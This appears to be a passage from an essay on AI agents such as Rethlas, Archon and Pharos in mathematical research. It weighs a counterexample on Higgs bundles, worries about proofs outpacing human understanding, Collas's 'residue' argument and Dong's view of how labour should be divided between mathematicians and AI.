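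The mathematicians then asked whether they could drop the condition on the genus altogether. Rethlas found several counterexamples. Ju and colleagues print one of them, which has genus 2 and rank 36 and comes from Aaron Landesman and Daniel Litt's solution of Prill's problem, a question about complex curves. The team guesses that mathematicians might have needed years to find this counterexample.

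This example does not quite show what the team says it does. Its Higgs field is not nilpotent, so it does not meet the conditions of the original conjecture. It does show that the stronger theorem needs some condition on the genus. For rank 36, the theorem applies only from genus 1,297 upward, so the theorem and this example together leave every genus from 3 to 1,296 undecided.

People contributed the question, the new definition, the first guess and the follow-up, and Yu evaluated the output. Rethlas noticed that an assumption was unnecessary and found an example in a distant field. Mathematicians usually give credit for such contributions, which go well beyond routine derivation. The mathematicians stayed involved, using each answer to learn more about which conditions mattered and to ask a better question. This is stronger evidence for a useful partnership than the Anderson result, where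 the question was fixed from the start. But it is one case that the team selected, without a count of the requests that produced nothing useful.

### Where the bottleneck moves

When AI speeds up one stage of research, work can pile up at the next. A biologist with twice as many hypotheses needs more experiments, but a computer can check a mathematician's extra proofs if an agent like Archon can formalize them. In mathematics, the backlog is therefore more likely to form after checking, when people try to understand proofs they already know are correct.

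This happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *Lean与Mathlib社区正式确认Alpöge与Claude合作的黎曼猜想形式化证明正确* (2026), a Chinese report, says that Lean's community certified the proof about a day after Alpöge released the code. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau expected that people would need up to five years to digest the version in ordinary language, which is about 250,000 pages long. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98% to 99% sure that the proof was correct even before the certification, but said that it would not change how people do research until they truly understood it. Earlier that month, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, ran the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs".

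Rethlas's proof caused no such congestion because it is two pages long and uses familiar methods. The worry is that congestion will occur when hundreds of such proofs arrive, or when proofs are far longer.

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, thinks that people who talk about saving labour misunderstand the purpose of the work. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematics. In this view, the product of mathematics is human understanding, which each reader has to rebuild by working through the material. AI makes the residue easy to produce, and proof assistants make it easy to check. Most of the effort lies in "reading, situating, repairing, teaching", which researchers still have to do, though nobody pays them specifically for it. Producing proofs faster then only widens the gap between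 the proofs that exist and what people understand.

Collas's best evidence is a case from the 1970s that didn't involve AI. William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the field. The field emptied within a couple of years, although Thurston believed that plenty remained to be discovered. The case shows that a large number of correct results arriving quickly can drive away the people who would have made sense of them, but one case can't show that AI will have the same effect elsewhere.

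The Anderson project meets Collas's standards fairly well. Collas criticizes OpenAI for publishing solutions to ten open problems without naming anyone readers could ask about them. The Peking University team signed its preprint, and Jiang and colleagues wrote a paper for algebraists that explains this result and seven others. By writing that paper, people did some of the work that remains after a proof is finished.

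Collas also sees a benefit similar to the one in the $p$-adic case. With AI, a doctoral student can test an intuition in an afternoon instead of over months, and finding out that it was the wrong question becomes "nearly free". Collas adds that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making. In the $p$-adic project, it was the mathematicians who introduced cohomological lift-independence.

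### The reply open to the team

In Zhang's profile, Dong concedes that mathematics is in danger if it means only proving theorems, but says he has never defined it that way. He ranks four abilities from the most common to the scarcest: proving theorems, posing questions, building theories, and applying mathematics to real problems in other fields. By this ranking, an AI that proves theorems takes over the lowest level and gives people more time for the others. Dong adds that specialists in neighbouring branches of mathematics often cannot read one another's work, and that AI can help them find tools they did not know existed. Rethlas's discovery of Jensen's theorem is a small example.

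The team's later work partly supports this reply. In September, Dong's group and several mathematicians published a new proof of a criterion that Yoichi Miyaoka and Shigefumi Mori had proved in 1986. The criterion concerns curves in a smooth complex projective variety, which is a space defined by polynomial equations. It gives a condition under which every point of such a curve also lies on a rational curve, meaning one parametrized by rational functions. The original proof uses arithmetic modulo $p$, although the statement doesn't involve it, and algebraic geometers had long wanted a more direct argument. Pharos, a newer agent from Dong's group, received only the problem and found the idea for one in about 20 hours.

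Mathematicians already knew the criterion was true, so the new proof is valuable only for what it explains and the methods it offers. Ju and Dong asked for this kind of value in their survey. The final theorem depends on four of the 273 facts that Pharos had verified, and the mathematicians still had to understand the argument, rewrite it, develop it further and check that it was correct. Collas says AI leaves this kind of work to people.

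The reply is weaker on how future mathematicians will learn to do that work. The team writes in the later version that a mathematician can guide Archon much as one explains a proof to a graduate student, by pointing out errors and the difficult steps. The comparison describes the supervisor's effort well, but the student may go on to become a mathematician, while Archon keeps some notes for the project. In a July 2026 interview, Jiazi Guangnian's (甲子光年) *甲小姐对话董彬*, Dong recommends studying mathematics because it trains people to notice small differences and gaps in an argument. Students have traditionally learned this skill by doing the laborious derivations that Dong now wants to hand to AI. They may instead learn it by questioning an agent's proofs, as Collas's example of the doctoral student suggests, but neither Dong nor Collas offers evidence that they will.

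Dong's division of labour may not last. In the same interview, Dong said he could see only six months ahead, and one section heading translates as "Taste is not reserved for humans". If agents acquire taste, they could also take over choosing the direction, which Dong's proposal leaves to mathematicians.
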